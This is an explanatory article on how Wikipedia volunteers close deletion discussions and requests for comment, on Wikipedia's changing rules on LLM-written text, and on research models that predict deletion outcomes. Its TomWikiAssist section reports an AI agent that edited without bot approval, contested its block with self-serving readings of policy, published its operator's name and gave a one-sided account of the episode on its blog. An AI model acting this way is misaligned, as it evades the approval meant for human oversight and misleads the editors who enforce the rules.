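# AI assistance in settling disputed community decisions under written rules

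## How volunteers close a disputed decision

Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia written by volunteers, has no editor-in-chief who can settle an argument about its contents. Its editors debate disputed questions in public, citing written rules, and then someone who took no part reads the whole discussion and writes a statement that ends it and records the outcome. Wikipedians call this person the closer and the statement the close. The closer summarises the discussion, weighs the arguments and declares a result, but does not simply count votes or rule on the merits of the dispute. A large language model (LLM), an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude that is trained on text to interpret and produce language, can now attempt each part of this work. How a model should behave when asked to do so depends on what the human job consists of.

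Two kinds of discussion show this work most clearly. In Articles for deletion (AfD), editors of the English Wikipedia debate whether to delete an article. Requests for comment (RfCs) cover a broader range of questions. An editor posts a neutrally worded question on a talk page, and notices on central lists draw in people from across the site. The answer may settle one sentence in one article or a rule for thousands of articles.

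Many AfDs depend on notability, Wikipedia's test for whether a subject may have its own article. Under the notability guideline, a subject normally qualifies if reliable sources with no connection to it have covered it in some depth. Fame and popularity do not decide the matter by themselves. Editors argue mostly about depth, since they can read the same newspaper feature and disagree about whether it is deep enough.

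### From nomination to appeal

AfD is the slow route to deletion, for cases where somebody objects or probably will. Under Wikipedia's deletion policy, administrators (editors the community has given extra tools) can remove obvious rubbish on sight, and any editor can propose an uncontroversial deletion, which goes through if nobody objects for seven days.

Before nominating a Wikipedia article for deletion, an editor should look for sources. According to Wikipedia's guide to deletion, not having heard of a subject is not a reason to delete its article. The nominator then puts a notice on the article, opens a discussion page with reasons, and lists it with the other current nominations. Anyone acting in good faith may comment, including the article's author. Most people begin with a word such as "keep" or "delete" and are expected to explain why. Editing can continue throughout, so a comment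 from the second day may be out of date by the seventh, and experienced participants return to strike out what no longer holds. The guide compares the process to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, because one person's oversight is unlikely to get past everyone if each participant checks the sources afresh instead of repeating what others said.

The discussion runs for at least seven full days. If few people have taken part, the closer can relist it to allow more time. Otherwise the closer reads the article and the discussion and looks for a rough consensus, which is the view that prevails after the closer weighs each argument by how well policy supports it. Rough consensus doesn't require unanimity and isn't decided by counting votes. The outcome may be to keep the article, delete it, merge it into another, turn its title into a redirect, or move it to a draft area for more work. Only administrators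 have the technical power to delete an article.

Sometimes neither side prevails, and the closer records "no consensus". In a deletion discussion, the article then normally stays, which is the result one side wanted. The default depends on the question and does not always leave things as they are. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, a deadlock over an article's wording commonly restores the version that stood before the dispute. A deadlock over contentious material about a living person often leads to its removal, and disputed external links stay out until editors agree to include them.

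An editor who thinks a close was mistaken should first raise it with the closer. If that fails, the editor can appeal an AfD close at deletion review. Wikipedia's deletion review page also expressly covers requests to delete an article that survived its AfD. A review normally lasts seven days and is itself decided by consensus. Editors can challenge RfC closes at a noticeboard that administrators watch. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, reviewers there generally ask whether the close was reasonable, not whether it was the best one possible. A new argument about the underlying dispute does not count as an objection to the close, because the editor making it should have raised it with the other participants while the discussion was open.

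After an Articles for Deletion (AfD) discussion closes as "keep" or "no consensus", editors may nominate the same article again once a reasonable time has passed. If they renominate it too soon, other editors tend to close the new nomination quickly, and repeated nominations in the hope of a different result can count as disruption.

### Describing a decision without making it

The first principle in Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions is that the closer describes what other editors have decided rather than deciding for them. Closers have discretion to judge whether the participants agreed and on what, but not to judge the subject itself. A closer who substitutes a personal opinion for the participants' decision has cast a "supervote". The word is usually an accusation, and Wikipedia's essay on supervotes explains that it implies the closer should have joined the discussion as a participant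 and left the close to somebody else.

Describing the outcome of a discussion still takes a good deal of judgement, because comments do not all carry the same weight. An argument's basis in policy matters most. A point about neutrality outweighs one about style, and a point based on the core of a policy outweighs one based on a minor part of it. Editors need not cite a rule by name, so the closer has to recognise policy arguments made in ordinary words. Closers give less weight, or none, to comments that ignore policy, misread the question or add no argument. A comment that amounts to "I agree with the previous editor" counts only after the closer has considered the more substantial ones. Closers also give little or no weight to comments from several accounts run by one person, or from people recruited to sway the result.

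Some of the advice warns closers against discounting comments too readily. If an editor wrote "support" but the comment plainly shows opposition, it counts fully as opposition. People sometimes comment very briefly because they find a proposal too absurd to merit a long reply. An unanswered rebuttal may show that one side has the better reasoning, but many editors never return after commenting, and others stop answering a participant who replies to everyone. Wikipedia's essay on arguments to avoid in deletion discussions lists reasoning that closers usually find unconvincing, but even that essay allows a weak argument that comes with a better one.

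The strength of the arguments matters more than the number of supporters. More supporters do not make an invalid argument valid, and repeating an argument does not strengthen it. But where a rule needs interpreting, the number of editors who read it one way is some evidence of how the community understands it. The advice on closing gives a range of 30 to 70 per cent support for "no consensus" results, which it calls a very rough guideline, and the strength of the arguments matters more as the figure nears either end. The advice does not specify whether to calculate the percentage before or after discounting any comments, and the two figures can differ a lot in a small discussion.

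Wikipedia's page on the wisdom of the crowd presents a more optimistic view of vote counts, on the grounds that better arguments persuade more people, so the count in a large enough discussion comes to reflect the strength of the arguments. That may hold for a request for comment (RfC) with two hundred participants who have read each other's comments. The count is a poor guide in an articles for deletion (AfD) discussion with a dozen participants, where three people who saw the same slogan can move the total by a quarter.

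A volunteer may close a discussion against the majority, within limits. If most people want to keep an article because they like it, and a significant minority gives policy reasons for deleting it, closing in the minority's favor is not a supervote. But when opinion leans heavily one way, the closer should overrule the majority only if its position has serious policy problems, such as keeping an article that nobody can verify, according to Wikipedia's essay on supervotes. An administrator who merely suspects that the majority is wrong about policy should comment and let someone else close the discussion.

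The closer must also be uninvolved. According to the advice on closing, the ideal closer does not care about the outcome. People who want to close one particular discussion, or who fear that another closer would reach a different result, probably should not close it. Even if the closer is impartial, a past edit in the subject area gives the losing side an easy objection. A closer should also reread any cited rule that is not already familiar and understand the subject well enough to notice when a participant gets it wrong. For the most contentious closes, the advice suggests a panel, typically of three administrators.

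Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia and later became one of its critics, objects to this arrangement. In *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, he takes the same advice as evidence that a closer picks a winner among competing views and makes no earnest attempt to represent them all. This is largely fair as a description of the close itself. A closer who imposes a compromise that nobody discussed commits a recognised kind of supervote. Under the consensus policy, the participants must work out any compromise before the close. An AfD gives them limited room to do so because an article either exists or does not, although merging and redirecting are intermediate options. The closer can still set out the losing arguments fairly and explain why they lost, which the advice on closing treats as among the most useful things a close can contain.

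These pages differ in authority, but a newcomer (or a model) can easily give them all the same weight. In their 2024 versions, the deletion and consensus pages are policies, and the notability page is a guideline, which ranks one step lower. The guide to deletion is an information page that explains how things work. The advice on closing and the pages on supervotes and arguments to avoid are essays, which contain the opinions of one or more editors and may reflect a widespread norm or a minority view. So the most detailed instructions for closers, including the 30-to-70 range, have no formal force. In practice, though, the community treats a few essays as nearly binding and gives the guideline on reliable sources the strength of policy. The page labels don't show these exceptions, so an experienced closer learns them by reading a great many closes.

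### The letter of a rule and its spirit

Under Wikipedia's one-sentence policy "Ignore all rules", editors should disregard any rule that prevents them from improving or maintaining the encyclopedia. The policy formalizes a distinction that comes up in all these disputes, between the letter of a rule (its literal wording) and its spirit (its purpose). Wikipedia's guide to deletion similarly requires closers to use their judgement so that the decision complies with the spirit of all Wikipedia policy and with the project's goal.

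Read loosely, "Ignore all rules" would permit almost any supervote, since a closer could always claim to be serving the project's goal. The advice on closing limits this by saying that closers should not normally rely on arguments that no participant made, so any case for an exception must come from the discussion. If a participant invoked the rule, the closer should identify the argument that justified the exception. The advice also recommends saying that the rule "could" apply, so that the result does not depend on one debatable claim.

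Disputes over radio stations show why editors sometimes appeal to the purpose of a rule rather than its wording. Wikipedia's notability guideline requires independent coverage, partly to prevent the encyclopedia from including subjects indiscriminately. But *Notability (media)*, a Wikipedia essay, acknowledges that newspapers and broadcasters seldom write about each other because doing so looks like free advertising for a competitor. A station may therefore matter a great deal to its region and still receive little coverage. One editor can reasonably argue that a strict reading defeats the guideline's purpose. Another can reply that the purpose is accuracy, and that nobody can write an accurate article about the station without independent sources. The essay takes the stricter view and holds stations to the general notability test. The closer has to report which reading the participants found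 persuasive, even if the closer prefers the other.

Someone who appeals to the spirit of the rules has an advantage when a deadlock would give them the outcome they want. On Wikipedia's consensus talk page, *Consensus/Archive 20*, an editor complained that when one group cites policy and the other asks for an exception under "Ignore all rules", long and contentious discussions almost always end in no consensus, and the exception then takes effect by default. This is one editor's impression, with no count to support it, but the mechanism is plausible. In a deletion discussion (AfD), those who want to keep an article despite the guideline need only prevent a consensus to delete it.

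### Why past decisions do not bind

Wikipedia keeps its old deletion discussions on file, and its guide to deletion describes them as "non-binding precedent". The essay *Articles for deletion/Common outcomes* records how various subjects have tended to fare, and it also warns that earlier results do not bind later ones. It gives "We always keep these articles" as an example of a weak argument. The argument is weak because notability depends on the sources about each article's own subject, and press coverage of one school or station is not evidence of coverage of another.

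Past decisions are evidence of how editors apply a rule, and closers have to know about them. According to the advice on closing, a closer whose decision differs from an earlier one on the same question should have some idea of what changed, even if only the number of people taking part. A new discussion with few participants is usually a bad basis for overruling a recent, larger one.

Size also matters because, under Wikipedia's consensus policy, a limited group of editors at one place and time cannot override a consensus of the wider community. For example, the members of a WikiProject, a group of volunteers who look after articles on one subject, cannot exempt those articles from a general guideline unless they persuade the wider community. Editors call an agreement within such a limited group a local consensus. A closer may find that a local consensus exists even if nobody in the discussion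 raised the point, which seems to conflict with the ban on importing arguments. The two are probably compatible, because editors also decided the site-wide guideline, so a closer who applies it is still reporting a decision rather than adding a personal one. It remains unclear how wide an agreement must be to count as more than local. According to a Wikipedia quick-reference page that covers precedent, the Arbitration Committee, the site's highest panel for disputes over conduct, recognised different levels of consensus but never listed them.

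Participants dispute precedent when past decisions conflict, when the rule behind a decision has since changed, or when they disagree about whether an earlier case resembles the present one. Rule changes are easy to document. Before 2017, editors assumed that a secondary school was notable if someone could find sources proving it existed. An RfC in February of that year ended the assumption, and another in 2021 put broadcasters under the general notability test. An RfC on train stations in July 2022 closed after 17 days with "clear consensus that train stations have no inherent notability", according to The Signpost (2022), the newspaper that Wikipedia's volunteers produce. A 2015 AfD that kept a secondary school therefore gives editors very little guidance on a similar school now.

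Disputes over whether two cases are alike need closer reading. The essay on media notability distinguishes stations that make at least some of their own programmes from relay stations that only rebroadcast another service, so two AfDs about "local radio stations" may have concerned different kinds of station. Reading the old discussions can also show that an apparent conflict between decisions isn't real. Articles on breaking news events, for instance, often survive because their AfDs end in no consensus, so an editor who later cites them as articles the community "kept" is misdescribing the outcomes. The written guidance may also contradict itself. One passage of the essay on media notability gives stations with nothing but licensing documents behind them a temporary presumption of notability, while another requires a licensed radio station to meet the general guideline, so each side of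 a dispute could quote the page accurately.

### An invented example: the local radio station

This case is invented, but each of its difficulties also occurs in real cases. An editor nominates an article about a local radio station for deletion. After seven days, seven people have said keep and five have said delete.

Three of the seven commenters who want to keep the article argue only that editors kept similar articles in the past. The other four cite a feature in a regional newspaper and half a page in a local history book. One of them adds that editors should not read the guideline too strictly, because newspapers rarely cover rival media. The five commenters who want to delete the article answer that the feature came mostly from the station's own publicity and that half a page is not significant coverage. One commenter on the keep side replies that the reporter also interviewed former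 staff, but nobody answers the objection about the book.

Two earlier Articles for Deletion (AfD) discussions concerned similar stations. Editors kept the article in the first. A request for comment then changed the guideline so that a broadcasting licence no longer counted in a station's favour and only significant independent coverage would suffice. Editors applied the new wording in the second AfD and deleted the article. A keep commenter objects to using the second AfD as a precedent because that station only relayed another station's programmes, whereas this one makes its own.

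| Comments | Reason given | Raw count | After discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keep | Editors kept similar articles | 3 | 0 |
| 4 keep | The newspaper feature and the book are enough | 4 | 4 |
| 5 delete | Neither source meets the tightened guideline | 5 | 5 |
| Share for keep | | 7 of 12 (58%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

The closer has good grounds for discounting the three comments, because they do not mention this station's sources and the one "keep" on record predates the current guideline. A more lenient closer might give the comments half weight, since past practice is still some evidence, making the count 5.5 to 5, or 52 per cent. The weighting changes which side is ahead, but all three figures fall within the 30-to-70 range, so the count cannot decide this case.

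"No consensus" is a defensible outcome here. Nine people engaged with the sources and split 4 to 5 over whether the coverage was significant. Because that is a question of interpretation, the numbers carry some weight, and they show no settled view. Under the deletion policy, an administrator who doubts whether there is consensus to delete will normally not delete, so the article stays.

"Delete" is also defensible, but it needs more justification. Wikipedia's page on what "no consensus" means describes closers who find a consensus after all because one side's arguments are much better founded in policy. A closer could find that here. The five editors for deletion examined both sources against the guideline now in force, while the four against it responded about the newspaper but did not answer the objection to the book. Support for deletion is only 56 per cent after discounting, so the close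 would have to rest almost entirely on its reasons. A "delete" without them could easily end up at deletion review, so the closer should explain the discounting, say why the first AfD has lost most of its force, address the claim that the second station was only a relay, and show where the case for the two sources fell short.

Either result is a supervote if it comes from the closer and not from the discussion. A closer who privately thinks the tightened guideline was a mistake supervotes by recording "no consensus" to save the article. So does one who finds a third newspaper story, which no participant mentioned, and lets it tip a discussion that had otherwise gone clearly towards deletion. A "delete" is a supervote if the closer chooses it because they believe an encyclopedia has no room for small radio stations, even if the five participants who wanted deletion had the better case. It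 is also a supervote if the closer reads the book, decides that half a page is too little, and attributes that judgment to the participants. Discounting weak comments unevenly has the same effect. If two of the five deletes had only agreed with the nominator, a closer who discounted the three thin keeps would have to discount those two just as heavily.

A plain "keep" based on the 7 to 5 count would leave the article where "no consensus" leaves it, but the count includes three comments with no argument about this station, and the result would set a stronger precedent than the discussion supports. Declaring a redirect to a list of stations as a compromise outcome would also be a supervote, because nobody proposed it. Wikipedia's essay on supervotes does tolerate a redirect if the closer states what the discussion found, labels the redirect as an ordinary editorial choice, and accepts that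 any editor who disagrees may undo it.

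## Wikipedia's rulings on AI text, and an AI agent that contested its block

In about two and a half years, Wikipedia editors went from rejecting general rules on LLM-written text to prohibiting nearly all of it in articles. The precedents changed while people were relying on them, so anyone who read only the earlier decisions would now misstate the community's position.

Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence lists the site's discussions of the subject from December 2022 to autumn 2025. The table below shows the RfCs in which editors tried to make or extend a rule about text, and adds the later results.

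| RfC | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Promote an existing page on LLMs to an official rule? | Overwhelming consensus not to |
| January 2024 | Require editors to check and disclose LLM text? | No consensus for any wording |
| December 2024 | How to treat chatbot comments in discussions? | Closers and administrators may discount or hide obvious ones |
| July 2025 | Delete unreviewed LLM pages on sight? | Overwhelming consensus in favour |
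| August 2025 | Count Markdown formatting as a sign of such pages? | Consensus against |
| August 2025 | Count emojis as a sign? | No consensus |
| October 2025 | Bar LLMs from generating new articles? | Guideline from November 2025 |
| March 2026 | Bar LLMs from generating or rewriting any article content? | Guideline, with two exceptions |

### From no consensus to a near-ban

Wikipedia's failed January 2024 proposal for a large language model policy would have required editors to check LLM output by hand, including any references in it, and to disclose that they had used a model and which one. Other editors could have removed text that broke either requirement without discussing it first.

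The RfC still ended without consensus for any wording, as a policy or as a guideline. The closer saw a view that participants broadly shared, but too few had explicitly supported it to declare it the consensus. The closer was disciplined in not announcing a rule that participants would probably have accepted, which would have been a supervote. The closer also disclosed how they weighed the arguments and what software they used, so critics could challenge the method as well as the result.

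By mid-2024, the Wikipedia community had rejected one particular page of proposed rules on LLM text, in the 2023 close, and had failed to agree on the wording of another rule, in the 2024 close. Neither outcome meant that the community had approved such text. The general policies on accuracy, sourcing and neutrality applied to machine-written sentences as they did to any others, and Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence gives this as the reason there is no single AI policy.

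The two RfCs of August 2025 show why a closer should distinguish "consensus against" from "no consensus". Editors had just agreed that administrators could delete a page on sight if it showed certain signs that nobody had reviewed the LLM's output, and they then considered adding two more. They decided against Markdown, a formatting notation that chatbots often use, because it does not consistently indicate LLM text. They reached no consensus on emojis. Editors added neither sign to the list, but Markdown would be harder to propose again because an editor would have to overcome a reasoned decision. For emojis, an editor would only have to persuade more people than last time.

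Wikipedia's first general rule on writing articles with large language models (LLMs) came that autumn and was very short. The original version described LLMs as useful tools that are not good at creating entirely new articles, and told editors not to use them to generate new articles from scratch. Willison (2025), a software developer who quoted the text on his blog, writes that it became a guideline on 24 November 2025. Read literally, it did not prohibit editors from generating new sections for an existing article or having a model rewrite an old one. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

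On 20 March 2026, editors replaced it with a much broader rule on the same page. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using LLMs "to generate or rewrite article content" in new or existing articles, with two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages, under separate guidance.

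Quartz's *Wikipedia editors ban AI generated articles*, which credits 404 Media and The Verge, gives the count as 40 to 2, while other reports give 44 to 2. Adair's figure of more than 40 participants fits either. Support was about 95 per cent on the lower count and 96 per cent on the higher. Both are far above the 30-to-70 range, so only a serious policy problem in the proposal could have justified any other result.

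The guideline's stated reason is that LLM text often violates several of Wikipedia's core content policies. Workload mattered too, and 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that administrative reports increasingly centred on LLMs and that editors "were being overwhelmed". According to the same report, Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline and edits as Chaotic Enby, had thought it unlikely to last because editors had been divided on the question before.

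An editor who generates a paragraph with an LLM, checks every reference in it and names the model would have met both requirements of the 2024 proposal, but would break the 2026 guideline. The editors who adopted the new rule did not have to overrule a decision in favour of LLM text, because nobody had ever made one. They only had to go further than an earlier guideline that many of them already thought too narrow.

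### What the change does to older cases

Wikipedia's rules can also change after an RfC has closed, through ordinary edits to the page. Two days after adoption, the guideline allowed LLMs to suggest "refinements" to an editor's own writing. A week after adoption, the version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) allowed only "basic copyedits". This narrowed the rule, since recasting a clumsy paragraph could plausibly count as a refinement but not as a basic copyedit. A June 2026 copy of Wikipedia's information page on large language models limits copyedits to spelling, punctuation, capital letters, simple formatting and the most minor stylistic fixes, such as splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting, which the guideline prohibits.

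Did the participants agree to the narrower wording? According to the guideline's banner, substantive edits should reflect consensus, and an editor accused of breaking the rule in its first week could fairly ask which version applied. Someone quoting the rule from memory, or a model that learned it from a news story that week, may well quote the superseded wording.

Under the information page, editors who know or are reasonably close to certain that an LLM produced some text need not find a specific error before acting. Whoever adds or restores the text must show that it complies with policy. An article that an LLM wrote can go through the normal AfD process on that basis. This makes "an LLM wrote it" a much stronger argument in a deletion discussion than it was in 2024, when a participant would have had to point to an invented source or a biased passage. Because the page is only an information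 page, a careful closer would attribute the presumption to the guideline and content policies it rests on. The page's label can mislead, since editors overwhelmingly declined to promote the same page in 2023, and it was an essay for some time before it became an information page.

The Wikipedia article "Artwork title" grew out of raw LLM output before Wikipedia had developed its advice on such text, and the information page still lists it as a surviving article. An editor defending a newly generated article might cite this precedent as proof that the community accepts such work. That would be a poor inference, because "Artwork title" predates both guidelines and its survival is little evidence that another article's text is accurate.

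### Comments and closes written by AI

Editors agreed on how to treat AI in discussions almost a year before they agreed on any general rule for articles. The December 2024 RfC on chatbot comments closed with a consensus that administrators and closers have discretion "to discount, strike, or collapse obvious use of generative LLMs", as quoted on Wikipedia's page on artificial intelligence. Striking a comment means drawing a line through it, and collapsing one means hiding it behind a link that readers can open. The consensus is now part of the talk page guideline.

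According to the information page, decision-making on Wikipedia is based on communication, editors are presumed able to come up with their own ideas, and comments that do not represent a person's thoughts are not useful in discussions. Repeated misuse of LLMs can lead to a block. Editors may still use an LLM to refine how they express their own views. Someone writing in a second language can have a model check their grammar, although the page includes a warning that the model may change their meaning.

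Discounting AI-generated comments is in tension with the principle that arguments count for more than the people who make them. If a chatbot correctly points out that a book mentions a radio station on only one page, the point is as good as if a person had made it. But rough consensus depends partly on what a group of people think after hearing each other out. A generated comment doesn't add a person to that group, and a reply can't persuade it. A reasonable closer could therefore give the comment itself no weight, and give full weight to any human participant who checked the book and took up the point.

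The limit to "obvious" use matters just as much. The guideline on article writing warns that some editors naturally write like LLMs, and requires more than stylistic signs before anyone imposes sanctions. Discounting a comment is not a sanction, but it can silence an editor just as effectively, and the editor may never know unless the closer mentions it. The remedy for whole discussions is gentler. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* says the talk-page guideline lets editors close a new topic if no human will explain its ideas in their own words, and reopen it once the person who started it does so.

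None of these rules addresses a close written by an AI. The timeline of discussions to late 2025 includes AI images, translation, deletion criteria and an idea for an AI system to help patrol recent changes, but no proposal about closing statements. The information page of June 2026 does not mention closing statements either. The near-ban does not apply to them because it covers article content, and a close is not part of an article. In December 2024, editors agreed to give closers discretion in handling participants' comments, but this gives participants no similar power over a closer who pastes in a model's verdict.

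Wikipedia's written rules currently neither permit nor prohibit AI-generated closes. The nearest thing to a rule is a general statement on its page on artificial intelligence that the community's consensus is to prefer human decisions over machine-generated outcomes "until the implications are ...". An editor could also argue that a generated close, like a generated comment, represents nobody's thinking. The analogy is imperfect because a closer is not there to contribute an opinion, but the concern still applies when the closer must judge which comments to discount.

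### TomWikiAssist

An AI agent tested several of these rules in March 2026, as a disputant rather than a closer. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* is the fullest account. Its author used Claude to help analyse the long talk pages but wrote the final text himself.

The account TomWikiAssist began editing in the first week of March. It ran on Claude, Anthropic's LLM, through OpenClaw, software that lets a model act without a person approving each step. Its operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The account worked mainly on AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several articles, including one on Long Bets that The Wikipedian considered competent enough to pass a casual check.

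Volunteers who review new articles flagged the writing as machine-made on 6 March. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page accepting responsibility for verifying what it added. Disclosure did not make the edits permissible, because the November guideline already barred generating new articles from scratch and Wikipedia requires automated accounts to get approval before they edit. ForkLog reports that Lebleu, who later proposed the March guideline, blocked the account for breaking the rule on unapproved bots. The block came before the near-ban of 20 March, so reports that describe it as enforcing that ban are wrong.

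Some days later Lebleu asked on the account's talk page what the agent had been for, in case it was still running. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length, naming its alleged operator. Another editor then tried to halt it by technical means. A similar attempt had worked before the block, but this one failed, and the agent posted a complaint under a heading that included the words "Conduct concerns". It cited three policies against the editors, noted that its block prevented it from filing at the administrators' noticeboard, and asked any uninvolved editor to consider doing so on its behalf. Administrators then removed its access to the talk page.

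Editors disagreed about whether the existing rules covered the case. In a discussion of AI agents that had drawn more than 140 comments from over 36 people, some argued that the rule against "bot-like editing" covered any automated account, whatever the technology. Others replied that the rule was designed for bots that edit at high speed and volume, and that this agent had edited at a human pace. The broader reading is more convincing. Approval exists so that people can examine an automated process before it starts changing articles, and an agent that edits slowly and passes for a person needs that examination at least as much as a fast one. Gizmodo's *AI agent runs the I'm being censored playbook* reports that the agent acknowledged in a blog post of 12 March that the block was in line with policy and that it had not applied for approval.

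### Testing its case against the editors

The civility complaint has the most merit. An editor had called the agent a "clanker", a derogatory word for a robot. Under Wikipedia's civility policy, editors should treat each other with respect, and insults are a common breach of it. Read literally, the policy covers conduct between people, so it may not apply to insulting a program. The policy's purpose is a better argument for restraint, because name-calling spoils a discussion for everyone reading it. It was also unclear whether the target was a program, since several editors suspected that a person was posing as an AI. An uninvolved reader could decide that the editor should have chosen another word, but that would not affect whether the block was right.

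The agent's harassment complaint stretches the definition of harassment. The agent described the attempt to halt it as "targeted interference with a contributor's ability to participate in a talk page discussion". Wikipedia's policy describes harassment as a pattern of repeated offensive behaviour that appears intended to target a specific person. If targeted interference with participation were enough, every block would be harassment, because a block interferes with one account's participation. The agent did have a smaller grievance, which it could have stated plainly. One editor had asked it a question, and another had tried to shut it down after it answered. That looks like poor coordination among volunteers facing something new rather than a campaign.

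The harassment policy cited in the complaint also restricts publishing other people's personal details, which Wikipedians call outing. Shortly before the complaint, the agent had posted the full name of the person said to be running it, which The Wikipedian describes as a potential violation.

The agent's weakest claim was that requests for its operator's identity were a personal attack on a private individual. The policy on personal attacks deals with disparaging remarks about people, and asking who runs an automated account is not disparaging. Wikipedia's bot policy holds operators responsible for what their bots do and expects a bot's page to identify the operator's account, so editors were entitled to ask for that account. A demand for the operator's legal name would have been different, and the agent could have said so, but according to The Wikipedian, it had volunteered the name before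 anyone asked.

Each of the three readings favoured the agent, and the complaint focused on the conduct of the editors who had stopped it. On its blog, where it was describing the block rather than contesting anyone's conduct, the agent applied the bot rule to itself correctly. The Wikipedian points out that the same blog portrayed the editors as hostile and left out the complaint the agent had filed against them. The agent probably understood the rules and could cite the right policy pages, but it read them as an advocate would, choosing the broadest meaning of a word wherever that helped its case.

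Blocked humans often contest their blocks, and Wikipedia's usual safeguard is to have someone uninvolved read the complaint. The agent showed some grasp of this when it asked for an uninvolved editor, although it asked for someone to argue its case rather than judge it. Unlike a human, an agent can produce a long complaint full of policy citations in seconds, and volunteers have to spend their evenings answering it. The Wikipedian judged that this agent caused far more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia.

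It is unclear how much of this came from the model. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* reports that the operator said he might have suggested that the agent write about the episode. The Wikipedian describes evidence that the operator changed the agent's code between the two attempts to halt it. A complaint shaped by a person's prompting is weaker evidence of how a model reads rules on its own, but it is still fair evidence of what editors will receive, because they see only the text and cannot tell whose idea it was.

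## Models that predict how a deletion discussion will end

Years before AI agents could cite policy in disputes with editors, researchers were training much simpler models to predict how a closer would decide a deletion discussion. Wikipedia suits this work because it keeps hundreds of thousands of finished discussions, each with the arguments and the recorded result on one page. The best models predict the result correctly more than nine times in ten. Whether a machine could close the discussions itself depends on what the models base their predictions on.

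### From a discussion to a forecast

Mayfield and Black (2019), in *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment*, defined the task in a form that later researchers have largely kept. The input is the text of one discussion, which consists of the nomination, the votes with their reasons, and any other comments. The output is a label, in their case "delete" or "keep". The correct label is the outcome the administrator recorded, with "no consensus" counted as "keep" because the article stays.

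An editor's bolded "keep" or "delete" is a strong clue to the outcome, so the researchers ran the test in two ways. In one they masked the bolded words, leaving only the reasons. In the other they also gave the model the number and percentage of votes for each side. BERT, a small language model from 2018, turned each comment into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. The researchers averaged these lists, adjusting for length, and a standard statistical classifier converted the average into a probability for each outcome. They used about 20,000 discussions and tested the model only on those not used to train it.

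Raw accuracy makes such a model look better than it is, because most AfDs end in deletion. A program that predicted "delete" every time would have been right in 74.0 per cent of cases. A model has to beat this majority-class baseline to show that it has learned anything. BERT reached 85.8 per cent with the votes masked and 93.5 per cent with the vote counts included.

Mayfield and Black also give Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

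kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a model answers "delete" 74 per cent of the time, as often as administrators do, they would agree by chance in about 61.5 per cent of cases. An accuracy of 93.5 per cent then gives (0.935 − 0.615) ÷ 0.385, or 0.83, which matches the reported figure. The masked version scored 0.62, and a model that always answers "delete" would score zero.

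### How much the vote count explains

A second paper, *Analyzing Wikipedia Deletion Debates with a Group Decision-Making Forecast Model* (Mayfield and Black, 2019), used the forecasts to study the debates themselves. Mayfield and Black extracted 402,440 Articles for Deletion discussions from 2005 to 2018 and analysed the 369,592 that had both a recorded outcome and at least one vote. Administrators followed the majority in 94.8 per cent of the discussions that did not end in a tie. Ties made up 7.6 per cent, and administrators deleted the article in about two thirds of those.

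By a rough calculation from these figures, a rule that ignores the arguments, follows the majority and deletes on a tie would be right about 92.7 per cent of the time. The full model's accuracy of 93.5 per cent is only 0.8 percentage points higher. Mayfield and Black found no significant difference in accuracy between a model given both the text and the votes and one given only the votes.

These results don't prove that administrators count votes. They would look the same if the side with the better policy argument usually attracted more people, an assumption made on Wikipedia's page about the wisdom of the crowd. But a model could score high just by counting votes, so a high score doesn't show that it can weigh arguments, which is the task a closer is needed for.

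The masked result of 85.8 per cent looks more like evidence that the model uses what editors wrote, but some of that accuracy probably comes from inferring the masked votes from the stated reasons and counting them. In a separate test, Mayfield and Black had BERT predict each editor's vote from the stated reason alone, and it was right 82.0 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 63.8 per cent.

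Accuracy also varied with difficulty. It was 97.3 per cent for discussions with five or fewer contributions that ended in deletion, and 85.3 per cent for discussions with more than ten contributions that ended in "keep". When the model had to forecast the outcome again after every comment, its accuracy fell to 79.7 per cent, even with the votes visible.

### Early votes and herding

The first vote in a discussion is a strong clue to the outcome. Mayfield and Black found that when the first voter wrote "keep", the article survived 62.2 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent for AfDs overall. When the first vote was "delete", the discussion ended in deletion 84.5 per cent of the time, against 63.9 per cent overall. Dario Taraborelli and Giovanni Luca Ciampaglia had reported a similar pattern in 2010 and called it herding, meaning that later voters copy earlier ones.

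Later votes may match early ones because voters copy each other, or because they are judging the same article. A well-sourced article will tend to attract "keep" votes both early and late, even if no voter reads what the others wrote. Mayfield and Black acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, partly because it did not include the articles. Other evidence is mixed. *Social and Language Influence in Wikipedia Articles for Deletion Debates* (Wang, 2023) measured how often each new vote agreed with the majority so far. Its preliminary results showed signs of "anti-herding", a tendency to vote against the majority, especially in longer debates.

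Wikipedia's elections for administrators are a useful comparison because editors also vote in public and one after another. *Governance in Social Media* (Leskovec, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg, 2010) found that the first few votes strongly predicted success, but that the order of those votes mostly made little difference. This fits voters responding to the same evidence better than it fits voters imitating each other. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined the comments beside 198,275 votes. Later voters deferred more ("per above") and cited less evidence. The effect of arriving late disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much text was already on the page, so people seem to stop adding evidence when they think others have covered it.

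Even when voters sensibly defer to people who voted earlier, this matters to a forecaster. Ten votes may come from ten people who each looked for sources, or from two who looked and eight who agreed with them. A model that relies on the tally will be equally confident in both cases.

### Citing a rule, or citing the right to ignore it

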